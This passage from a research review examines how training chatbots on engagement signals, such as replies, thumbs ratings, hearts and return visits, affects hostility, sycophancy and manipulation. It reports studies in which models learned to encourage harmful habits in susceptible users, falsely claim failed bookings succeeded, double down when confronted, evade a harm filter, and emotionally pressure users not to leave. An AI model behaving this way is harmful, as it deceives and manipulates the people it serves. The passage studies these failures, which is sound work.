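| Any reply, minus highest probability | 8.5 ± 7.8 | 5.5 ± 5.8 |
| Any reply, minus joyful reply | 16.0 ± 7.1 | 6.5 ± 5.6 |
| Ordinary BlenderBot, minus joyful reply | 8.5 ± 6.5 | 3.0 ± 5.2 |

Both increases over ordinary BlenderBot are small enough to be chance, and reliably testing a 3.5-point difference would take more than a thousand responses from each method. The evidence for a difference between selecting for any reply and selecting for joyful replies is much stronger. It is stronger still if the three labels that ignore tone are pooled and compared with the three that depend on it, which gives a gap of 9.8 ± 4.0 points for controversial responses and 5.5 ± 3.2 for unfriendly ones.

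The choice of signal almost certainly affected how hostile the responses were. It is less clear that rewarding replies made BlenderBot more hostile than it already was, since about half of the 16-point difference comes from the joyful label making it less hostile than usual.

These margins treat every response as independent. If all the methods were tested on the same 200 conversations, a paired analysis would be more precise, but it would require the individual judgements. But comparing six signals with the baseline on six behaviours gives 36 comparisons, and one or two of those would look significant by chance.

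The judge is another source of error. It agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time, but only about one response in ten was unfriendly, so it could be wrong about as often as the behaviour occurred. Errors that affect all methods equally would mostly obscure the differences between them, which is a reason to distrust the exact rates more than the direction of the differences.

### Whether the responses worked by provoking people

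Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected messages may have provoked users into writing back. This is a guess. They never sent the reranked responses to users, so nobody knows whether the unfriendly ones would have got more replies.

The size of the effect suggests that the classifier favoured hostility only slightly, if at all. If each of the 20 candidates had an independent 9% chance of being unfriendly, about 85% of conversations would have at least one unfriendly candidate, and a classifier that always ranked unfriendly candidates first would pick one in all of those conversations. The actual rate was 12.5%. Candidates for the same conversation probably resemble each other, so 85% is too high, but 12.5% is still far below it.

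When the classifier selected for any reply, the share of responses that sought information rose by 15.0 points, with a margin of 9.5, the clearest change the signal produced. The selected responses also went off topic slightly more often. Questions can be tiresome, but they are a gentler way to get replies than escalation.

Controversial wording might also have been common in lively conversations without causing them. If people who discuss politics with a chatbot tend to write a lot, the classifier would learn to associate political remarks with replies, whether or not the remarks prompted them. Reranking compares candidate responses for the same conversation, which removes the influence of the conversation itself but not the learned association between political wording and replies.

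Pang and colleagues tried to train a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would express anger or disgust, but gave up when its accuracy reached only about 55%. This suggests that developers would find it hard to penalise responses that will anger people. It also makes it less likely that the classifier for predicting replies had learned to identify such responses, although hostile wording could predict replies without predicting anger.

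The system was also weak by current standards. Pang and colleagues, who published the work in March 2024, used BlenderBot, which had about 3 billion parameters. They did not use reinforcement learning, which could have pushed the chatbot much further towards whatever the classifier rewarded. They note that anyone who tried it might need to prevent the chatbot from exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

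### Longer conversations on Chai

Chai sent its reranked responses to real users. Irvine and colleagues started with a 6-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. Adding reward models trained on user behaviour lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

The reward model with the best retention (+30.3%) lengthened conversations by only 16.8% in the same test. It predicted both that the conversation would continue and that the user would not press the button for a different response. The reward model that predicted only continuation produced longer conversations but much less retention (see the first section), so the gain in retention shouldn't be read as a result of the gain in conversation length.

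That button lets dissatisfied users reject a message without arguing about it. Users whose chatbot selected messages for continuation pressed it 8.7% less than users whose chatbot had no reward model. They should have pressed it more if that selection had filled Chai with messages they disliked. This is the best evidence that selecting for continuation need not make a chatbot unpleasant on average.

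Chai's star ratings suggest the same thing. The app asks users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8%. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points. So avoiding responses that people rated badly kept them talking more than seeking out the best ones did. If bad messages generally kept people talking, avoiding them should have shortened conversations.

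Irvine and colleagues also found that stronger selection lengthened conversations further. Going from four candidates to sixteen added 13.6%, and each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off. If the signal rewarded provocation in some situation, a company with more data and computing power would get more provocation.

In their trial, Irvine and colleagues did not measure how the chatbots behaved, including their tone and hostility, or users' wellbeing. They also did not separate out users who were arguing, so even a large effect in arguments could disappear in their averages. Suppose 2% of conversations contained a dispute, and provocation doubled the length of those conversations (both figures are invented). If they were otherwise as long as the rest, the average length would rise by 2%. By comparison, a one-second delay in the chatbot's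 responses shortened conversations by 3%.

Hostility would also be harder to measure on Chai than on BlenderBot, because Chai users choose characters to talk to, and someone who picks a villain may be pleased when it insults them.

### A friendlier result at Meta

Meta's later character chatbots became both more engaging and more pleasant. People use them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to talk to invented personalities. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They built the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version against the current one.

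Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which a user engaged with the chatbots. Depth is the total amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth, for version 13. On each measure, seven of the eight public versions improved on the one they were tested against, and five did so by more than the margin of error. Letting the characters make pictures added 1.7% to breadth when Meta introduced it, so better conversation was not the only reason for the gains.

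The tone also improved, according to a language model that judged responses to a set of internal conversations. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, and the share of cooperative responses rose from 75.1% in version 3 to 92.3% in version 7. Preachy responses became less common.

The timing of the measured improvement doesn't support the conclusion that training for engagement makes chatbots nicer. Meta released version 8 three weeks after the launch, and the published sentiment figures stop at that version. So almost all of the improvement happened before Meta had large numbers of public conversations to learn from. The cooperative share peaked in version 7 and had fallen to 87.9% by version 12. "Cooperative" means only that the chatbot did what the user asked instead of refusing. Nie and colleagues report no measure of hostility.

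The study's closest thing to a test of pushback was a set of conversations in which annotators mildly challenged the chatbot to see whether it would stay in character. Violations of the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. But a character whose creator had made it quarrelsome would pass this test by quarrelling, so the drop doesn't show whether the chatbot escalated less often.

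### Annotators as the main reward

The more important difference from BlenderBot and Chai is what Meta rewarded. Annotators read pairs of responses to the same conversation and picked the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, using a standard formula in which each response gets a score r:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. These scores were the main reward in reinforcement learning.

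The annotators saw the messages they were rating, so they could mark an insult down even if it would have drawn a furious reply. With a continuation label, that reply would count in the insult's favor. The annotators were still judging engagement, though, so they may have rewarded drama that users later regretted.

Signals from real users had a smaller role. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would press thumbs up, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples. For a logged conversation, they generated several responses, scored them, and kept the best one if its score was high enough. They then trained the chatbot to imitate these responses.

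In a small study, these predictions mostly matched the annotators' reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better. So in ordinary chat, annotators may largely like the same things that keep people writing. That match could hold overall but fail in arguments, which are presumably a small share of the traffic.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues concluded that the models of user behaviour were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons. Two concern thumbs feedback:

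- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it on the final answer, which teaches the reward model to prefer long answers to questions.
- They also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when people are thanking each other and saying goodnight, which teaches it to prefer flattery.

The other two could affect continuation signals as well:

- The balance of good and bad labels differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image-making, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the response. This is close to the alternative explanation for the BlenderBot result.
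- The models paid too much attention to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest response. In an argument, such a model might give everything the chatbot could say a low score, and barely distinguish a calm defence from a taunt.

None of the four reasons is that the signals rewarded hostility. Nie and colleagues were worried about flattery and shortcuts.

When a user says goodbye, a polite farewell from the chatbot tends to earn a thumbs-up, but the user then stops writing, which a continuation label scores as 0. Training on that label would encourage the chatbot to resist the user's goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) raises the possibility that anger at such resistance keeps some users writing.

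### The failure of version 12

Training too hard against an imperfect reward model can teach a chatbot to write responses that score well but don't please users, as happened with version 12, released in November 2024. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of test conversations in which the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. Version 12's win rate on public conversations jumped to 70.7%, but the breadth of actual engagement was flat and its depth fell by 2.9%.

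Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. A higher rate is a warning that the chatbot has changed in ways that make the reward model's scores unreliable.

The limit is a rule of thumb, and Meta's results only partly fit it. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% and increased depth by 18.2%. After Meta adopted the limit, version 14 reached 68.1% and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 12 stood out because its win rate was 70.7% on public conversations but 43.7% on internal ones, a far wider gap than for any other version.

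A cap on the win rate protects against a reward model that predicts engagement incorrectly. It wouldn't help if provoking people increased engagement, because the reward model's predictions would then be correct. The A/B tests wouldn't catch the problem either, since they also measure engagement.

Nie and colleagues also found that a chatbot's habit can grow during training even when the reward model neither rewards nor punishes it. They hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They tested only emojis, but sarcasm and irritation are also matters of style. A chatbot that has been sharp with a user once may continue, and training on such conversations could strengthen the habit even if the reward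 ignored tone.

### Training over several turns

All three projects rewarded single responses, so they leave open whether rewarding whole conversations would make provocation more or less attractive.

Some results from these projects hint that longer horizons are hard to use. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how many more messages a user would send and how many more words they would write, but could not train an effective classifier for either. On Chai, requiring two further messages worked better than requiring one, but requiring four or eight brought no further benefit. A single response seems to be of some use in predicting whether the user will write back, but of very little use in predicting how long they will stay. If so, continuation signals are most usable over the same short span in which provocation is most likely to be rewarded.

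Google tried reinforcement learning for open-ended conversation before any of these projects appeared. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on crowdsourced data and tested it live on users of Google Assistant. It did substantially better than a strong supervised system on several measures, but the study was not about hostility.

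Recent projects have mostly moved away from rewarding conversation length. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has an assistant talk to a simulated user over several turns and rewards the average rating per turn. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains against a simulated user and rewards success at the task.

A chatbot's incentive to prolong an argument depends partly on whether training adds up a user's ratings or averages them. Suppose a satisfied user would rate a single good answer 0.9 and leave, while an annoyed user would rate each of five turns of argument 0.3. The ratings add up to 1.5 for the argument and 0.9 for the good answer, so the chatbot earns more reward by arguing. If the ratings are averaged, the argument gets 0.3 and the good answer still gets 0.9, so the chatbot gains nothing by dragging the argument out.

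No published study seems to have trained a current assistant to maximise conversation length over several turns and then measured how it treats people who disagree. The most similar study is *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), which uses a simulated user to find responses that lead to more or less engagement by the end of a conversation, and trains the chatbot to prefer those that lead to more. Engagement means whether the user has fully expressed their thoughts and feelings in emotional support conversations, and how much the user agrees to give in conversations where the chatbot asks for a charitable donation.

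The donation task comes close to rewarding a chatbot for winning an argument. When a user pushes back by refusing to donate, the chatbot scores higher if it changes their mind, whether by giving a good reason or by making them feel guilty. The simulated user learned its behaviour from recorded conversations, so what the chatbot learns about using pressure depends on how realistically the simulated user responds to pressure.

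## What happens when an assistant is trained on thumbs or return visits?

Unlike continuation signals, thumbs feedback lets users mark an answer as bad. A developer who trains on it therefore has less reason to worry that the assistant will learn to start quarrels. But users can also press thumbs-down because they didn't like being contradicted, and the log doesn't show whether they objected to the answer's manner or its content.

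In the first section's invented figures, capitulating got better thumbs feedback than holding. How strongly that feedback discourages provoking depends on how the developer scores it. Among users who left a rating, 83% approved of capitulating, 45% of holding and 8% of provoking. If the developer instead scored each thumbs-up as 1 and everything else as 0, the averages would be 10%, 5% and 1%. The order is the same, but provoking trails holding by only 4 points, because a thumbs-down scores the same as no rating.

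Nie and colleagues also found at Meta that real ratings cluster at the friendly endings of conversations, so a model trained on them may learn more about saying goodbye than about handling arguments.

### The GPT-4o update that its testers liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward and allowed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

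Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users. Their thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage were favourable. The model also did well on the company's automated evaluations, though none of the evaluations required before a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the test seemed to like it. The A/B test measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to produce, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem.

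The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was behaving unacceptably, and changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not include a comparison with a version trained without that reward. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

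Neither account is about users arguing with the model. OpenAI listed "fueling anger" among the model's faults, but it seems to have meant that the model amplified the user's own anger. OpenAI doesn't describe the model becoming hostile to users who disagreed with it, and this version would probably have given in to a user who argued.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test of training on approval. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses from Meta's AI assistant would get a "love" reaction, shown as a heart. They then added its score to the helpfulness and safety rewards for an assistant built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, first offline and then in an A/B test with at least a million user prompts per version.

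| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it is clearly above zero. The 9.7% gain has a similar margin and is only just above zero. Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10.

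The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and when hearts were weighted most heavily, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. By contrast, when Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot's messages for getting a reply, a larger share of the messages sought information.

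Han and colleagues did not look separately at users who were arguing. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where disputes are presumably uncommon. Their closest evidence is that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users tend not to react warmly when turned down. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

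An assistant that corrects a user probably faces a similar penalty. When the dispute is about a date or a capital city, no safety reward would offset that penalty, but the helpfulness reward might. The hearts model could not offset it, because it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

Hearts also have no negative counterpart. A rude reply and a dull one usually both score 0, so this signal discourages provocation mainly by withholding a small reward. An assistant trained to earn hearts could respond to an angry user by agreeing or by politely ending the conversation. Ending the conversation avoids both escalating and giving in, but it doesn't help a user who has a mistaken belief.

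Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they track retention. They compared users who were still active 8 to 14 days after their first visit with those who were not, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts each person sent on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation with staying, thumbs-ups had a weaker one, and thumbs-downs had a negative one. But this compares different people, and those who like an assistant are likely both to leave hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that training an assistant to collect more hearts will bring more people back. The A/B test could have measured that effect, but its published results cover only hearts, not return visits.

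### Training on simulated thumbs

A developer can't ethically give real users a chatbot that may learn to encourage drug use, so the most detailed experiment on approval used simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to be safe. They then repeated the following steps:

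1. The model talks to simulated users, each with a different opening message.
2. Another language model predicts how each user would rate the response, from 1 to 10. It gives a probability for every rating, and the score is the average weighted by those probabilities. For example, a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 6 gives 7.4.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The rest are discarded.
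4. Training makes responses like those in the top group more likely and responses like those in the bottom group less likely.

The labels are relative. A hundred out of 1,600 conversations get a thumbs-up even if all of them were mediocre, so training can pick up small differences in what users prefer.

Williams and colleagues tried four settings. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversation ended after the model's first response. In the other two, the model could respond twice.

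| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

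Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some of it carried over from one setting to another. For example, a model trained only on the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

Most of these results are sycophancy, as one would expect from training on approval. The booking setting is more relevant to pressure. When the model couldn't give users the ticket they wanted, it sometimes questioned whether they should want it, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. This isn't escalation, because the user hadn't objected to anything, but it shows that rewarding approval doesn't always make an assistant go along with the user. When an assistant can't give users what they want, it can also avoid a bad rating by trying to change what they want.

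The advice setting is the weakest part of the experiment because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, so the simulation rewarded bad advice by design. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both this and a booking tool that never works are unrealistic.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues then gave most users in the therapy setting an independent character, which made them harder to exploit. They called the remaining users "gameable" because harmful responses could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

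A little algebra shows why the small share didn't protect anyone. Let s be the share of gameable users, g the rating points gained by encouraging one of them, and l the points lost by encouraging an independent user. A model that can't tell them apart does better by encouraging everyone only if

s × g > (1 − s) × l.

If g and l are equal, encouraging everyone raises the model's average rating only when s is above 50%. At 2%, it would sharply lower the rating. But a model that can recognise the gameable users gains s × g and loses nothing, so targeting them raises its average rating however few there are. A popular assistant would have many such users even if their share were small, and in a blog summary of the work, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of these users in the training data matters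 more than their share.

The model easily learned to recognise gameable users. At first, it saw notes describing the user as gullible or independent. When Williams and colleagues replaced these with an irrelevant cue (gameable users liked red and independent users liked blue), the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. They suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

Pushback is a much more obvious cue than a favourite colour. If people who object reward different responses from people who don't, this kind of training could teach an assistant to treat the two groups differently, and average scores across all users might not show it. The experiment doesn't show which responses objectors would get, but with thumbs as the signal, they would get whatever they rate highest.

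### What the independent users received

Of the users in the experiment, the independent ones come closest to people who resist an assistant. Williams and colleagues wrote two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking some to get through his shifts. The versions differed only in two character traits. The model told the dependent version to take the drug. It congratulated the independent version on his three days, said it wanted to challenge his belief that he needed the drug for work, and suggested exercise or meditation.

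That second response is firm and kind, so its manner is close to holding. But the model was still giving people what they wanted. According to the instructions for predicting an independent user's rating in the overspending version, the user "would like the chatbot to tell them not to overspend". A user who wants approval and resents a refusal belongs in the gameable group, and for that group training removed the firmness.

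Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which half the users were gameable and both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. After training, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful. So were 20% of those with independent users, who wanted honest advice but got bad advice because they resembled gameable users.

This version comes closest to including an argument. In their general instructions for longer conversations, Williams and colleagues told the simulated therapy users not to agree blindly, to press for decisive answers and to avoid compromises. But they also told the users to want validation, and they measured whether the model encouraged harmful behaviour, not whether it became hostile when pressed.

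Williams and colleagues challenged a trained model directly in at least one case. The model had urged a woman with a spending problem to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. A message from an "external observer" pointed out that it had advised similar people against such purchases. The model replied that her traits made her an exception and asked why it should change an approach that was working so well. Williams and colleagues report that models confronted like this tended either to end the conversation or to double down. So a model trained to please users didn't necessarily give in to criticism, at least when it came from someone other than the user. This observation is based on a few transcripts, and the training had not included any such exchanges.

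### Fixes that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked. The tests were insensitive in any case, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable.

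The other approach used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant began talking users out of booking instead, and the filter mostly missed this.

In the therapy setting, the filter flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost everything the model wrote. The researchers attribute this to slightly more indulgent responses getting past the filter and earning slightly better ratings than other permitted responses. Training then pushed the model further in that direction, beyond anything it had been rewarded for.

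Suppose a developer filtered out open insults and trained a model on whether users continued the conversation. If mildly goading messages drew more replies than polite ones, the model might still learn to goad harder than any example that passed the filter. The risk is probably smaller with thumbs ratings, since users would have to approve of the goading.

### What Claude's users rated highly

These users were simulated, which leaves open whether real people reward an assistant for misleading them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured disempowerment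 potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes:

- Reality distortion potential, as when the assistant confirms a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion potential, as when a user lets the assistant decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential, as when a user has the assistant write every message in a romance and sends them unchanged.

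Claude models rated the severity of each from none to severe, and more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, reality distortion potential was the kind most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were much more common in some areas, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

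To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds than to rated conversations on average.

The comparison can't show that the disempowering features caused the thumbs-ups. People who ask a chatbot to settle moral questions may rate more generously than people who ask it to fix code, although the pattern held across subject areas, which makes that explanation less likely. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful response.

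These conversations contain a lot of amplification but little arguing with the assistant. In one group, the assistant called people "abusive" or "monsters" and praised users' confrontational plans, and users took its verdicts as grounds for more aggressive behaviour towards neighbours, relatives and business rivals. Users rarely pushed back when seeking moral verdicts, and did so only somewhat more often when asking what to do. The ratings therefore support the claim that people approve of an assistant that takes their side, but they don't show what people do when it refuses to.

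Ratings fell well below average when a transcript showed that users had actually acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. The method partly explains the low ratings, since the researchers often identified such cases from expressions of regret. Still, the drop suggests that ratings given after people see the consequences could be more informative than ratings given straight away. Delaying ratings wouldn't help with false beliefs. Users who had come to believe something untrue still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't found out.

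Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also tested a more common kind of reward model, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected responses were disempowering about as often as the responses overall. So although users who pressed thumbs up appeared to prefer disempowering responses, this reward model neither favored nor penalized such responses.

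### Choosing a model by whether users come back

One argument for training on return visits is that it could correct for flattery, since people can stop using an assistant they find empty or irritating. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the failed update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

But the same update had apparently also done well on return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tested these on users. One, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI still released HH, which was the update it later withdrew.

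In this case, approval and return visits both favoured flattery. The same outcome was possible in the first section's worked example, where capitulation won once returns had enough weight. There is also some experimental support. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes people who said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot, although this was a stated intention rather than observed behaviour.

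A longer test might have had a different result. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated HH as soon as it was public, and some might eventually have left, but OpenAI withdrew it too soon for anyone to find out.

OpenAI had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to returns because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Many users surely do return because it is useful, but people can also return for other reasons. When OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but a measure based on return visits would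 count them as successes either way.

Some users also become attached to a particular model. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some complained that the newer GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength.

Commercial pressure to raise return rates continued after the failed update. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI's chief executive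 had declared a "code red" and was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more speculative projects.

Little of this is detailed enough to show how return rates affect an assistant's behaviour. OpenAI's accounts and the New York Times investigation don't give the size or length of the HH test, the difference in return rates, or any result for users who disagreed with the model. They describe return rates as a way to choose between finished versions, not as a reward in training. Chai and Meta have published more figures, but for character chatbots. Han and colleagues would like to explore retention, among other signals, in future training.

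## Do people stay, return and approve when a chatbot resists them?

The worked example in the first section used invented figures and assumed that provoked users write back more than others but return less. Experiments on chatbots that resist people give some idea of how realistic those assumptions are, though most cover only a single conversation or message, and few include open hostility.

### Companion apps that object to a goodbye

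The most detailed evidence on whether people stay comes from users who were trying to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all, rather than just closing the window. In three sets of logs, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so users who say goodbye tend to be the more engaged ones.

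The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot before sending something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked the replies for six kinds of emotional manipulation. The chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, imply that leaving would hurt it, press them for an answer, ignore the farewell, or act as if they weren't allowed to go.

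| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure, that 37.4% of replies were manipulative, leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The most common tactic was complaining that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. The harshest tactic, physically or verbally restraining the user, appeared in 13.4% of the manipulative replies, or about 5% of all replies from the five apps other than Flourish.

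In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' training produced this behaviour, developers asked for it in their instructions, or it emerged as a side effect. Chai, which tested reward models for continuation on its users, had the lowest rate of the five apps in the table. If that kind of selection reliably taught chatbots to behave this way, Chai might have come near the top. Its low rate is weak evidence against such an effect, since the apps differ in many other ways and Chai may have changed its system since that test.

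### How people answered a chatbot that wanted them to stay

De Freitas and colleagues tested five of the tactics from the audit on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to groups, which determined how Jessie replied. Participants could then press a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for extra time, but didn't know this in advance.

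The table gives the averages for what people did after Jessie's answer.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Messages | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (control) | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
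| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five tactics beat the control on all three measures. There is also some sign that more forceful tactics drew more replies. The arm-grabbing message, which the paper calls coercive restraint, drew 0.61 more messages than the mild complaint that the user was leaving already (margin of error about 0.50). But begging drew no more than the mild complaint, and the promise of one more thing, which isn't hostile, drew more than twice as many messages as the arm-grabbing message.

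The control message may make the tactics look stronger than they are. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, so few people would answer it. A friendly question, such as whether the user wanted to talk about anything else first, might also have kept some users writing, but the experiment didn't test one. It therefore shows that objecting to a goodbye draws more replies than accepting it, but doesn't show whether pressure draws more replies than a polite invitation.

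The comparison also depends on whether engagement is measured in messages or words. People who got the teaser, which promised one more thing, wrote only about five words per message, typically something like "Sure what is it?", while the other groups averaged about ten. The teaser and the arm-grabbing message therefore drew nearly the same number of words, with a difference of 1.3 and a margin of error of about 6. A developer would clearly prefer the teaser if they counted messages, but would have no reason to if they counted words.

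### Anger, curiosity and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt when Jessie's answer arrived, and how enjoyable they had expected it to be to continue. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through a particular feeling. Roughly, the estimate for anger is

how much the message raised anger × how much more people wrote per point of anger,

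with the other feelings held constant. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for every tactic, but none of the increase in time spent. The researchers suggest that angry people fired off a quick retort or correction and then left. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect. Guilt and enjoyment explained nothing.

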